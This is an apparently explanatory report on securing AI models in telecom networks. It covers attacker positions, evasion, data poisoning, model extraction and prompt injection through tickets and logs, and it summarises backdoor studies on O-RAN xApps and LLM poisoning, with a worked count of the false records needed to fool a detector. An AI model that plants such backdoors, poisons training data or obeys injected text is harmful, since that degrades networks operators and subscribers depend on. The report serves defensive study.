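# Securing AI systems in network infrastructure from training data to deployment

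## Where AI sits in a network and who could interfere with it

Telecom operators use artificial intelligence (AI) models to detect faults, predict congestion, steer traffic between radio cells and sort reports from equipment and customers. Some models now also propose or carry out repairs. Securing such a system means protecting the model, its training data and the surrounding software from manipulation, theft and unauthorized use. Security by design means deciding on those protections while planning the system and maintaining them through every later stage, instead of adding them after deployment.

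The AI lifecycle consists of design, data collection, training, testing, deployment, operation (often with retraining) and disposal. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit past examples. In operation, the model processes new inputs, which is called inference. *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025), a report from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, covers most of these stages for telecom networks. Because networks are critical infrastructure, ETSI's experts expect that operators may need a separate test bed for any new model. Some models keep learning in live operation, so their evaluation has to continue as well.

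### How an operator runs a mobile network

A phone connects by radio to a base station. Base stations and their antennas form the radio access network, which connects to the core network. In a 5G network, the core registers each phone, sets up its data sessions and applies the operator's policies, such as how much capacity a video call should get. All this equipment produces measurements, logs, traces and alarms, together called telemetry. Staff in a network operations centre watch the telemetry, open a trouble ticket when something breaks or a customer complains, look for the cause, and change a setting or send a technician.

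Managing a network is a loop of measuring, interpreting, deciding and acting. Models do much of the interpreting, where there is more data than people can read, and operators now let them make some of the decisions and carry out some of the actions too. Someone who can alter a model's input may therefore change how the network behaves without logging in to the equipment affected. Nobody can check a model's rules by reading them the way a programmer reads code.

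Most of these models are predictive, which means they take in numbers and return another number or a category. ETSI considers such conventional models sufficient for many telecom tasks, including detecting anomalies and predicting hardware failures. Language models, which read and produce text, suit other tasks, such as customer care, reviewing faults after they occur, and writing a new firewall rule once a conventional model has detected a threat.

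### Three places where models work

The 5G core has a component for prediction, the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF). 3GPP, the mobile network standards body, wrote its specification, and ETSI published a version in May 2024. The NWDAF subscribes to events from the core functions that handle registration and movement, data sessions, user traffic, policy and subscriber records. It can also take data from the operator's management systems and from outside applications. A coordinating function fetches data from a source only if the same data is not already being collected, and a repository stores the collected data and the finished analytics.

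Within the NWDAF, a training function produces the models, and an inference function runs them on current data and answers requests. The two may sit in separate NWDAFs, in which case the model has to travel between them. Other core functions request the NWDAF's predictions and determine what to do with them. The NWDAF does not act on the predictions itself, and under the specification it has no information about how those other functions work internally.

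*AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Release 19, a later edition of the standard. The core's policy function sets quality-of-service values for each data session. Up to Release 18, it set the values, fetched data on the user's experience and corrected the values, often repeating this several times. In Release 19, the NWDAF can supply predicted values, which the policy function passes on for use in the live session, to avoid those repeated corrections. But the corrections also relied on comparing the values with the service the user received, so a wrong prediction may now have more effect before anyone makes that comparison.

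As a safeguard against bad data, the specification allows the NWDAF to delete a phone's data from any period when the phone behaved abnormally and train a new model without it. The deletion is optional, and it helps only if the system has already identified the phone as abnormal.

In the radio access network (RAN), models run on the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC). The RIC is part of O-RAN, an architecture that splits the base station into units with open interfaces so that an operator can combine parts from different suppliers. The survey *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the controller. The near-real-time RIC acts within 10 milliseconds to 1 second and hosts control applications called xApps. The non-real-time RIC works on timescales above a second, manages policies and model training, and hosts applications called rApps. Third parties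 can write both kinds of application. An xApp receives measurements and events from the base stations over an interface called E2 and sends instructions back the same way. The survey's examples of machine learning in O-RAN include allocating radio capacity, classifying interference and identifying unauthorised base stations. The near-real-time RIC acts too fast for a person to approve each decision, so any check has to be automatic or done beforehand.

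The operations centre is the natural place for a language-model agent. An agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as a command that changes a configuration. In the operations centre, it works from text. ETSI describes language models that search system logs for the cause of a fault, and others that read the free text in a trouble ticket and route the ticket to the right team. A model can then draft what ETSI calls a course of action, which consists of steps for a technician, configuration changes, code patches, or a mixture. It may use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search of stored documents supplies extra text for the model's input. If the draft contains only configuration and code changes, the network's systems can apply it without human involvement.

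Once the ticket is closed, a language model can also write up the remedy as a standard procedure, which the operator can feed back into the model. If a bad remedy gets through once, the model could later recommend it as accepted practice.

### One measurement, from phone to network change

Suppose a phone at the edge of a busy cell measures how strongly it receives its own base station and a neighbouring one. An xApp uses such measurements for load balancing, moving phones out of crowded cells. The table shows the measurement's route, as Kirana and colleagues describe it, and where someone could interfere.

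| Step | What happens | Who could interfere, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | The phone measures both signals and reports the values to its base station | The phone's owner, or malware on the phone, sends false values; a transmitter nearby changes the signals themselves |
| Collecting | The base station sends the values, with its own counters, over E2 to the near-real-time RIC | A supplier or intruder in control of the base station's software alters them on the way |
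| Storing | The RIC keeps the values in a shared data layer, a database for all xApps | A hostile xApp overwrites them, where access rules are weak |
| Inference | The load-balancing xApp runs its model, which predicts congestion and picks a better cell | A supplier has hidden unwanted behaviour in the model |
| Acting | The xApp instructs the base station to hand the phone over | An intruder in the xApp sends an instruction that the model never produced |
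| Reusing | A copy of the measurement goes into a data lake, a large historical store from which the operator trains the next model | An insider or intruder changes records in the store |

Because the last step feeds data back into training, a false value can harm both the immediate decision and every model that later learns from it. Encrypting the links would protect values in transit, but a phone can still send a false report over an encrypted link.

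Live networks already contain similar chains. According to PhoneArena's *T-Mobile is no longer just a traditional network*, the US operator T-Mobile analyses smartphone signals to work out where to concentrate network capacity, and its chief executive, Srini Gopalan, has described automatic changes to the tilt of its antennas.

In the 5G core, the chain has an extra step because the NWDAF passes its prediction to a separate function before anything changes. An attacker who can alter the prediction in transit does not need to tamper with the data or the model. In the operations centre, the stored record is a log entry or a ticket, and any customer can write the text of a ticket.

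### Where an attacker can stand

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, sorts attackers by what they control: training data and perhaps its labels, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs at run time, or merely the ability to send queries and read the answers. In a network, people in quite different positions hold these powers.

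The subscriber device is the cheapest position for an attacker to obtain, since anyone can buy a phone and a SIM card. Its owner controls the inputs that come from that device and, where the operator trains on live data, a small part of the training set. An attacker would probably need many devices to shift a statistic for a whole cell.

An attacker with a radio transmitter can jam or add signals without a subscription or access to the operator's software. This can make phones and base stations accurately report conditions that the attacker created. The attacker can only influence equipment within the transmitter's range.

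A malicious xApp runs on the controller itself, where decisions are made. It may have been hostile when the operator installed it, or an intruder may have taken over a legitimate xApp. Its permissions determine whether it can read measurements, change them or issue its own commands.

Suppliers provide equipment, software libraries, training data and finished models, so they can access the parameters and source code before the operator has seen either. Even a well-meaning supplier can be a risk if attackers have broken into its systems. AT&T's chief technology officer, Jeremy Legg, told Reuters in October 2026 that third-party software and AI agents pose risks beyond an operator's own network, and he questioned whether the open-source community follows comparable security standards. Terje Jensen, global business security officer at the Norwegian operator Telenor, says in TelecomTV's *Autonomous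 networks are one thing* that he wants suppliers to report vulnerabilities before a patch exists, so that Telenor can take other measures in the meantime.

An insider is an employee or contractor with legitimate access to the data lake, the training software or the operations tools. They can change training records, copy a model, or loosen the limits on an agent. An outsider with a stolen password can do much the same.

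Outside users of an interface include customers, who submit tickets, and other operators, which exchange data and analytics about roaming phones through designated NWDAFs under the specification that ETSI published. In Release 19, as Taksande and colleagues explain, an application that the operator does not host can also train a model jointly with the NWDAF. Each side keeps its raw data and shares only intermediate results, which protects privacy but still gives an outside party some influence over what the model learns. Customers' AI agents are a newer kind of outside user, and AT&T told Reuters that it is working on ways to verify whether an agent that asks for access to an account acts for the account's owner.

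Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they know its parameters. In a black-box attack, they have only its inputs and outputs, or a substitute model of their own. NIST considers white-box knowledge a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst adversary, and considers black-box attacks the most practical. A supplier or insider may well have white-box knowledge of a network model, but a subscriber normally does not.

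### What attackers want, and the attacks they use

NIST distinguishes three goals for attacks on predictive models: wrong decisions (an integrity violation), loss of service (an availability breakdown), and theft of data or the model itself (a privacy compromise). ETSI also lists abuse, in which the attacker uses a working model for their own purposes. Abuse is a particular concern for agents because they already have permission to act.

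In a network, an attacker can pursue one of these goals as a step toward another. ETSI describes an attacker who causes a false diagnosis to misdirect the response team during a second attack elsewhere. Another suppresses the warning about a failing part so that the equipment breaks down later. A third steals monitoring data to plan the next move. An attacker can also cause loss of service through queries alone, by sending inputs that take the model unusually long to process.

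An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. The change, called a perturbation, can be too small for a person to notice. ETSI cites research in which small perturbations made models classify abnormal signals as normal with high confidence.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker alters training data so that the resulting model behaves wrongly. A backdoor is behaviour an attacker plants in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so tests without the trigger are likely to miss it. ETSI gives the example of a load-balancing model that overloads particular cells when the trigger arrives. According to NIST, backdoor poisoning is the only attack in the research literature that requires control of both the training data and the later input. In a network, someone who can tamper with the data lake would also need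 a phone, a transmitter or some other way to deliver the trigger.

Model extraction means rebuilding a model, or a close copy of it, from its outputs to queries. The owner suffers a loss, and the attacker can also use the copy to practice evasion attacks in private.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions or suggestions. It is indirect when the text arrives through data the model reads, such as a log entry. ETSI rates the risk of prompt injection as high for language models that process customers' tickets, and warns that downstream systems may execute instructions hidden in a log.

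### How far operators had gone by late 2026

By October 2026, AT&T and T-Mobile had automated some tasks in their live networks but still relied on people for difficult faults. AT&T told Reuters that it automatically analyses trouble tickets to identify possible fixes and, in some cases, automatically carries out the repair. When cell sites go down, T-Mobile uses AI to readjust the antennas at neighbouring sites to cover part of the gap.

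T-Mobile also used its self-organising network during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. According to the company's chief technology officer, John Saw, the network reconnected roughly two-thirds of customers in the first hour, and nine in ten had coverage again by the end of the eighth. Most customers had service again before they had power. These are T-Mobile's own figures, and without a comparison to a similar storm under manual control, it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed to the recovery. They do show that the system makes large-scale changes to a live network.

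The two companies' examples expose them to attack in different ways. Moving antennas after an outage is a single type of response to a single type of event, which limits what an attacker could gain from it. Repairs that start from a ticket involve a wider range of actions, and people outside the operations team may have written some of the input text.

Legg told Reuters that handing an entire network to autonomous systems is still "years away", because complex problems still need human intervention. He did not cite security as the obstacle. But in March 2026 AT&T's chief data and AI officer, Andy Markus, said that the company skips long pilot phases and puts AI directly into production in its network, back office and customer service, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Said It Generated 5x Return on AI Investment* (2026). Both statements can be true if AT&T uses AI in production for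 many separate, fairly narrow tasks.

Control applications are spreading as well. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that Verizon, another large US operator, will deploy Ericsson's controller for rApps nationwide. An rApp that Verizon wrote already removes a manual step when fixed wireless customers move between radio technologies, and the operator plans to test and deploy others that detect anomalous cells and explain the causes of faults. Ericsson claims more than 100 rApps from more than 100 members of its programme. An operator that draws on such a catalogue allows code from more suppliers to influence its radio network.

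AT&T told Reuters that it uses encryption, multi-factor authentication and human oversight of data access. Saw told Reuters that T-Mobile is spending more on monitoring and response and works with vendors to fix vulnerabilities quickly. T-Mobile has reason to take these measures, because its data breaches, including those of 2021 and 2023, affected more than 100 million customer accounts in total. TelecomTV reports a survey by IBM and the TM Forum, an industry association, in which 72 per cent of communication service providers believed that their AI was trustworthy but only 14 per cent could produce evidence for it.

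## How securing a learned model differs from securing ordinary software

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, so an attacker can change a router's behavior only by changing its code or settings, or by exploiting a mistake in them. A learned model also runs on code, but the same training program can produce a good or bad model depending on the data. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) treats training as the most critical phase of the lifecycle because it establishes the system's normal behavior.

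An attacker can sometimes degrade a learned model without writing code or falsifying records. The Open Source Security Foundation's white paper *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (2025) describes an insider who edits the file that sets how much training data comes from each source. The insider changes an even split to 70/30 in favour of the less reliable source. Each record still passes validation, but the model trained on the new mixture is worse.

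### Why a model has no faulty line to fix

A router's designers can specify which packets are valid and what the router should do with each kind. An operator can specify the aim of a traffic-steering model, such as keeping phones connected and cells below capacity, but trains the model because nobody can write down the best cell for every combination of measurements.

Testing every possible input to a model is impractical. If a model takes ten measurements with 100 possible values each, there are 10^20 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 3,200 years. ETSI notes that mathematical bounds on a model's output make some formal verification practical. Such a bound can show that small changes in the input keep the output within a certain range, but the output may still be a poor choice of cell.

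A malicious input to ordinary software usually works because a programmer made a mistake, but an evasion attack can succeed without one. According to ETSI, the attacked system "simply behaves as it should", and the attacker has found an input for which that behaviour is wrong. NIST adds that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that support much of modern cryptography. Developers adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

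Many of these defences only reduce an attacker's chance of success, and OpenSSF warns that they are weak against someone who can keep trying. If a filter has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each malicious input, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting at least one through.

A programmer can often correct one function in ordinary software without changing the rest of the program, but retraining a model to correct one decision can change others, because the model uses the same parameters to process many different inputs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises developers to reassess security with every new version of a model, which for some systems could mean several times a day.

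A model can also become less accurate when nobody has changed it. New buildings, new phones or a popular new video service alter the traffic, and the patterns the model learned no longer fit. Engineers call this drift. Drift matters for security because an attacker can imitate it. OpenSSF describes an attacker who adds plausible but unrepresentative data over several rounds of retraining, so the model gradually goes wrong without setting off the drift alarm.

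Finally, a model can reveal the data it learned from. In membership inference, an attacker uses the model's answers to work out whether a particular record was in the training set. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs data from the answers. ETSI describes another attack, in which an attacker who can also add training data inserts artificial examples whose labels encode information about the genuine records. The trained model gives out that information when the attacker submits the same artificial inputs. Encrypting the training database does not stop any of these attacks, because the information leaves through the model.

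### A router bug and a poisoned model

Two hypothetical cases illustrate these differences. In the first, a router's software has a memory-safety bug. It reserves 256 bytes of memory for a field in incoming packets but never checks the field's length. A longer field overwrites neighbouring memory, which can crash the router or let the sender run code on it. In the second, an intruder has altered records in a network operator's data lake. The traffic-steering model trained on them sends phones to an already crowded cell whenever a certain rare pattern of signal strengths appears.

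**Discovery.** A code reviewer can spot the missing length check, and automated tests with malformed packets can expose it by causing a crash. Reviewing the steering model's code would find nothing, because the training program worked correctly. Code review is still worthwhile because it could catch an attacker's change to the training script or the data mixture. The first sign of the altered records would probably be complaints about slow service in one cell, which could have many innocent causes. According to OpenSSF, tools that try to explain a model's decisions have limited ability to reveal hidden backdoors.

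The person who finds the router bug can also follow established procedures for reporting it. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) write in *Securing AI* that these procedures, developed over 40 years, have shortened the time to a fix in many cases. But if the operator trained the steering model on its own data, there may be no supplier to notify and no other customer with the same fault.

An engineer can usually reproduce the router software's crash by sending the oversized packet to the same version. With a saved copy of the model and the right measurements, the engineer can also repeat the bad steering decision. Recreating the model through training is harder. OpenSSF expects that a second training run will rarely produce an identical model, so it recommends keeping a snapshot of the data, configuration and software, and accepting an approximate match. Records of which data went into which model help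 the engineer trace the bad decision to its source.

When a router patch adds a missing length check, a reviewer can see that it closes the hole. To repair a model that was backdoored through its training data, the operator has to find the altered records, remove them and retrain. Any altered records the operator misses may preserve the backdoor. Retraining from the old parameters is also risky, because a backdoor can survive further training.

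A conventional patch outside the model can still help. The NCSC suggests placing fixed rules on top of a model to block damaging actions. A rule against moving phones into a cell above 90 per cent load would limit this attack while the operator retrains, although the model would remain poisoned.

**Testing.** Regression tests repeat earlier cases to check that a repair has not broken anything else. For the router, they include the oversized packet and a set of normal ones, and each test passes or fails. A model gets a score, which can hide new errors. Suppose the old model chose well in 9,500 of 10,000 test situations and the retrained one in 9,600. Retraining may have corrected 300 old errors and introduced 200 new ones. If those 200 all involve emergency calls, the higher score is misleading.

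The test data may also be poisoned, because developers commonly set aside part of the training data for testing. Poisoned records from the data lake can then end up in both sets, and the poisoned model can pass. Hand-picked cases kept in separate storage avoid this problem and work much like ordinary regression tests. OpenSSF also proposes running the evaluation in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor, to produce a tamper-proof record of the model, the test set and the score. This prevents staff from misreporting the result, but the evaluation can still miss a backdoor.

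A digital signature on a software release lets the router check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it since. If a release has a bug, the operator can return to an earlier signed release that predates the bug. Signatures protect a model file in the same way, as long as the receiving system verifies them. But in this case the model was poisoned before the operator signed it, so the bad model carries the operator's own valid signature.

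Ericsson's *MLSecOps*, a white paper from February 2024, recommends keeping signed versions so that an operator can return to a known good state. If the training data was poisoned slowly, the operator may not know which version was good. The older model may also suit current traffic less well, and the fault will return at the next retraining if the poisoned records are still in the data lake.

### How much of AI security is ordinary security

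The differences arguably get too much attention. Models run on servers, load outside libraries and answer through ordinary interfaces, all of which attackers already know how to break into. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories argue that conventional cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematically designed ones if the attacker has access.

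They support the argument with known incidents. In late 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch, a widely used library for building models. The standard installation tool installed the attacker's public copy instead of the genuine one, and the copy then collected usernames, system settings and files from the computers it was installed on. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in a file format that can run code when the file is loaded. Others were still turning up there a year later, despite several added protections.

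Attackers can also use stolen passwords to compromise AI systems. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) cites research by IBM's security team showing that attackers with valid credentials could poison training data, steal models and reach connected data lakes on commercial platforms for developing models, including those of Microsoft and Google. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a paper on devices that connect to the brain, likewise treats attacks on the systems for storing, delivering and retraining models as identical to attacks on cloud software in general.

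ETSI partly shares this view. It finds that designing a model and writing its software raise the same security problems as any software project, with none specific to machine learning. That may understate the risk, because OpenSSF lists an attack in which the attacker builds hidden layers of computation into the model's structure that stay inactive until a trigger phrase arrives. This backdoor is in the design itself and doesn't require poisoned data.

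For a network operator, the strength of Smith and Ingram's argument depends on who is attacking. An intruder with an administrator's password would find it easier to replace a model file than to calculate a perturbation. But the argument assumes that the attacker has access, so it leaves out subscribers, who can send false measurements without breaking into anything. The incidents Smith and Ingram cite also come from general AI software, although an operator that uses the same libraries is exposed to the same attacks.

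Smith and Ingram think conventional security checks often miss the changed aims of attackers, who may break in by ordinary means to slow a model down, reduce its accuracy or flood staff with false alarms. A security team that looks mainly for stolen files and new administrator accounts could overlook an intruder who has only made the fault detector less accurate.

### Attacks on the environment and attacks on the model

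Telecom engineers had drawn this distinction before most of these publications appeared. Patrik Teppo, a security architect at the equipment maker Ericsson, presented *AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks* in May 2024 at a telecom security forum held by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. He separated threats to the AI environment from threats specific to AI (Teppo, 2024).

Environment threats affect what surrounds the model, such as storage, software libraries, hardware and communication links. They include supply-chain attacks, denial of service and unauthorized access to training data. AI-specific threats are the poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks in NIST's taxonomy. Teppo advised operators to assess both but to begin with traditional controls, which work against environment threats and also reduce some AI-specific ones. In his view, defences designed for AI-specific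 threats were still being researched, and operators would have to adapt them to each use.

Later publications kept the distinction but used it differently. In March 2025, NIST limited its taxonomy to attacks that exploit how models learn and left attacks on the platform to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. By August 2025, OpenSSF had covered both kinds of attack in one process. Supply-chain attacks appear at every stage of that process's lifecycle except monitoring, and they are the only threat it lists for automated software building and testing.

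The combined approach fits networks better, because one incident can involve both kinds of attack. The intruder in the data lake attacked the environment by gaining access and attacked the model by altering what it learned. The operator would need to close the access route and also retrain the model, since retraining alone would let the intruder poison it again. The distinction is still useful after an incident because it helps the operator remember to make both repairs.

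### What MLSecOps adds to a release process

DevOps is a way of working in which the same automated process builds, tests, delivers and monitors each software change. MLOps extends the process to data and models, and MLSecOps adds security checks to every stage. The table draws on the papers by Ericsson and OpenSSF. They agree closely, but OpenSSF built its framework on Ericsson's, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

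| Stage | Usual practice for software | What MLSecOps adds |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | List the threats and rank the risks | Include poisoning, evasion and model theft; build the safeguards alongside the model |
| Data preparation | Few checks, since data does not shape the program | Approve untrusted sources, log access and changes, scan for poisoning |
| Experiments | Try out prototypes | Record every training run, test under drift and attack, sign a reference model |
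| Building the training process | Review code and test it with malformed input | Try to corrupt the model through its inputs; compare new models with the reference model |
| Integration | Isolate the build system and scan outside libraries | Apply the same checks to training and inference software |
| Delivery | Sign packages and verify them on arrival | Verify a model separately when it arrives without the rest of the product |
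| Retraining | No equivalent | Check the integrity of new data; evaluate each new model in a secure environment |
| Live use | Control access and encrypt data | Check inputs; limit queries to make model extraction harder |
| Monitoring | Raise alerts for crashes and errors | Track accuracy, drift and unusual inputs |

Integration and delivery change least, because a model file needs much the same protection as any other file. Data preparation changes more and can be only partly automated. Ericsson points out that an odd record in the training data for an anomaly detector may be an attack or a real event that the model needs to learn from. Someone who knows the network has to judge which it is.

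Retraining is the largest addition to ordinary software security. A manager can approve a software release every few weeks, but a model that retrains daily leaves little time for manual review, so OpenSSF calls for automatic validation and a way to return to an earlier version. Attackers can also target the automatic checks. One method OpenSSF lists is to send harmless but statistically extreme inputs, which set off repeated drift alerts until staff start to ignore them.

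The process also needs people with expertise in both machine learning and security. According to OpenSSF, the data scientists and machine-learning engineers who build models know much less about security on average than traditional software developers. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among eight roles, including an engineer who runs security tests and responds to incidents.

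There is little evidence that the whole process works, particularly for telecom. Zhang and colleagues tested their version on a pedestrian-detection system and found that security measures involve trade-offs with performance. A steering model that must respond within a second may face different trade-offs. The Ericsson and OpenSSF papers are guidance, and neither reports a trial in a live network. Ericsson describes MLSecOps as a layer on top of existing security, which should already be mature. An operator with poor password controls or unpatched servers would do better to fix those first, as Teppo's 2024 advice also implied.

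## Protecting the training data against poisoning

Operators train models on telemetry that the network produces, so an attacker can sometimes poison the training data by using the network as a customer, without breaking into a data store.

### How network records become training data

*From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu et al., 2026) surveys where O-RAN data comes from. Phones and radio units produce raw signal samples and measurements. The base station's processing units condense these into performance counters, such as a cell's throughput or error rate. A management system stores counters from the whole network, together with fault reports and configuration records. Operators usually train models there, because no other component holds data from as much of the network, and then send the finished models to the controllers or base stations. The decisions of xApps and rApps also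 become data, so one model's mistake can end up in another model's training set.

An attacker can poison training data during collection by generating traffic. Suppose an operator trains an anomaly detector on a month of traffic that it assumes is normal. Throughout that month, a few hundred infected phones connect briefly at three in the morning, so the detector learns to treat such connections as normal. Encryption and signatures don't help because the phones really did connect and every record is genuine.

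The next stage is cleaning the data. ETSI lists the usual steps, which include rescaling numbers to a common range, combining many measurements into a few, and removing duplicates and private details from text. These steps can magnify the effect of a false value. For example, if software rescales throughput figures of 0 to 100 to run from 0 to 1, a single false figure of 10,000 squeezes all the genuine ones into the lowest hundredth of the scale. Removing duplicates discards the extra copies when an attacker submits the same false ticket 500 times, but it doesn't catch 500 differently worded ones.

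Many models also need labels, which are the correct answers for past examples. A technician may supply a label by entering the cause of a fault when closing a ticket. An existing security tool may label traffic as malicious or benign, and any attack it misses enters the training set as benign traffic. An insider can also change labels without changing the measurements, so checking the measurements would not reveal the tampering.

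An intruder can alter many stored records at once unless permissions on the data store prevent it. Altering just a few can also do harm, because some records affect training more than others. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and learns from a numerical reward after each one, and the software keeps these experiences in a memory buffer. *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (2025) describes an attack on models that decide when small base stations should sleep to save energy. High rewards are scarce in that task and carry much of the useful information. The attacker makes these high rewards negative, so a small number of changes teaches the model to avoid its best decisions.

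Each retraining repeats all these steps and gives the attacker another chance. The new data also reflects the current model's decisions. If a poisoned steering model avoids a cell, few new records will come from that cell, so there may be little evidence to correct the error.

### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

Let D be the genuine training records and P the attacker's records. The operator trains a model with parameters θ, and the attacker chooses P with that training in mind:

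Operator: θ(P) = the θ that gives the smallest total error on D and P together

Attacker: choose P, with at most k records, to make A(θ(P)) as large as possible

A measures how useful the trained model is to the attacker. The two levels are nested because P affects A only through training. To compare two sets of false records, the attacker has to work out which model the operator would get from each.

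For a very simple model, the number of false records an attacker needs can be calculated by hand. Suppose a detector learns the average number of connection requests per device per hour and raises an alarm when a device exceeds twice that average. It trains on 1,000 genuine records with an average of 50, so the alarm level is 100. To send 120 requests an hour without an alarm, the attacker must raise the average to 60. The attacker sets each false record to 99, just below the current alarm level. With m false records, the new average is (50,000 + 99m) / (1,000 + m), which passes 60 when m reaches 257. Eleven phones, each producing one record an hour, could supply that many in a day.

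A neural network has no such formula, so an exact solution would need a new training run for every candidate P. The attacker would also need complete access to the model and the dataset, as Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues point out in *How to Poison an xApp* (2025). Attackers without that access can use a substitute model or a fixed method that has worked elsewhere.

The choice of A separates two kinds of poisoning. If the attacker wants to lower overall accuracy, A is simply the model's error on ordinary inputs. For a backdoor, it has two parts:

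A = success rate on inputs with the trigger − λ × error on ordinary inputs

The number λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. When λ is large, the best poison leaves ordinary performance unchanged.

Suppose an unpoisoned fault detector classifies 97 per cent of its test records correctly. Poisoning that lowers overall accuracy might reduce that to 85 per cent, which a routine test would reveal. A backdoored detector might still score 97 per cent while missing nearly every fault whose records contain the trigger. If the trigger occurs by chance in one record in a million, a test set of 10,000 records has only about a 1 per cent chance of including it.

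The trigger can be the attack that the detector is supposed to catch. ETSI cites work by Nguyen and colleagues, who added specific patterns of malicious activity to a training set as benign activity. The resulting models otherwise performed well but consistently failed to detect those patterns. ETSI also warns that poisoned data could lead a repair model to propose steps that fix the visible fault but leave an exploitable weakness. A test that checks only whether the fault is gone would miss that weakness.

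### Backdoors in radio controllers

Lacava and colleagues tested backdoors in xApps that divide radio capacity among an operator's tenants, such as service providers sharing the network. They trained the models by reinforcement learning on data recorded on Colosseum, a large network emulator with real radio hardware. Acting as an attacker who wants to favour particular tenants, they altered measurements and rewards during training so that the models learned to respond to a chosen pattern in the measurements with a chosen allocation. In operation, the attacker produces this pattern by tampering with the data that base stations send to the controller over E2.

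TrojDRL and SleeperNets are two published methods for poisoning reinforcement learning models during training. TrojDRL alters measurements and rewards while the model is still gathering experience. SleeperNets rewrites a training episode after it ends, so the attacker knows how the whole episode went before deciding what to change. In one study that compared them, the attacks succeeded up to 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers ran the poisoned xApps on a working O-RAN system in Colosseum, a wireless network emulator, users' average throughput fell by 87 per cent. They also built triggers, the inputs that activate the malicious behaviour, from combinations of several measurements, which are harder to notice than one strange value.

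*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) used Colosseum recordings to test four poisoning recipes, including the same two. BadRL poisons only the moments when the model's estimates are most sensitive, and Q-Incept inserts invented experiences into the memory buffer. The model received eight measurements, including throughput, error rates and signal strength, over 20 time steps, then chose between a normal action and one that degraded service.

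Without a trigger, the poisoned models scored slightly above zero, about what a healthy controller would get by always choosing the normal action. With a trigger, their scores fell to between about −3.8 and −4.7. In another test, where the trigger could change the measurements freely, three of the four attacks made the model choose the harmful action every time.

At least one attack, TrojDRL, poisoned a large share of the training data, with the trigger present in half of all training episodes. No subscriber could alter that much of an operator's data, but a dishonest supplier who trains the xApp could, and Uddin and colleagues assume this kind of attacker. Their results provide little evidence about attackers who can only send false measurements from a few phones.

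### How few documents can poison a language model

Experiments on language models suggest that an attacker can poison a model by tampering with a small share of its training data. In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of poisoning up to that time. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on more text, in most cases about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter.

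The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured this using perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text.

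The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training text. With 250 of them, the backdoor worked in models of every size and raised perplexity by more than 200, but with 100 it didn't work reliably in any. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest's.

To poison the detector that learns an average, an attacker would need 257 false records if there are 1,000 genuine ones and 2,565 if there are 10,000, because each genuine record pulls the average back. Ordinary text probably has no such effect on a backdoor, since it doesn't contain the trigger and so offers no examples against it. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

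Most operators are more likely to fine-tune an existing language model than to train one from scratch. Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, such as old tickets and their solutions. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The model still refused when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar phrase.

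An operator should therefore ask how many training examples one outsider can contribute, not only what percentage of the data might be false. However, the study didn't test poisoned trouble tickets, and 250 poisoned documents is not a safe limit for every model. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the finding holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code. The study also didn't test whether backdoors from the initial training survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. The rate depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data.

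Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the false documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. It also says the attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training set. Both points are weaker for an operator that often retrains on customers' tickets, because any customer can submit text and the operator has little time to inspect it.

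### Federated learning and the limits of the median

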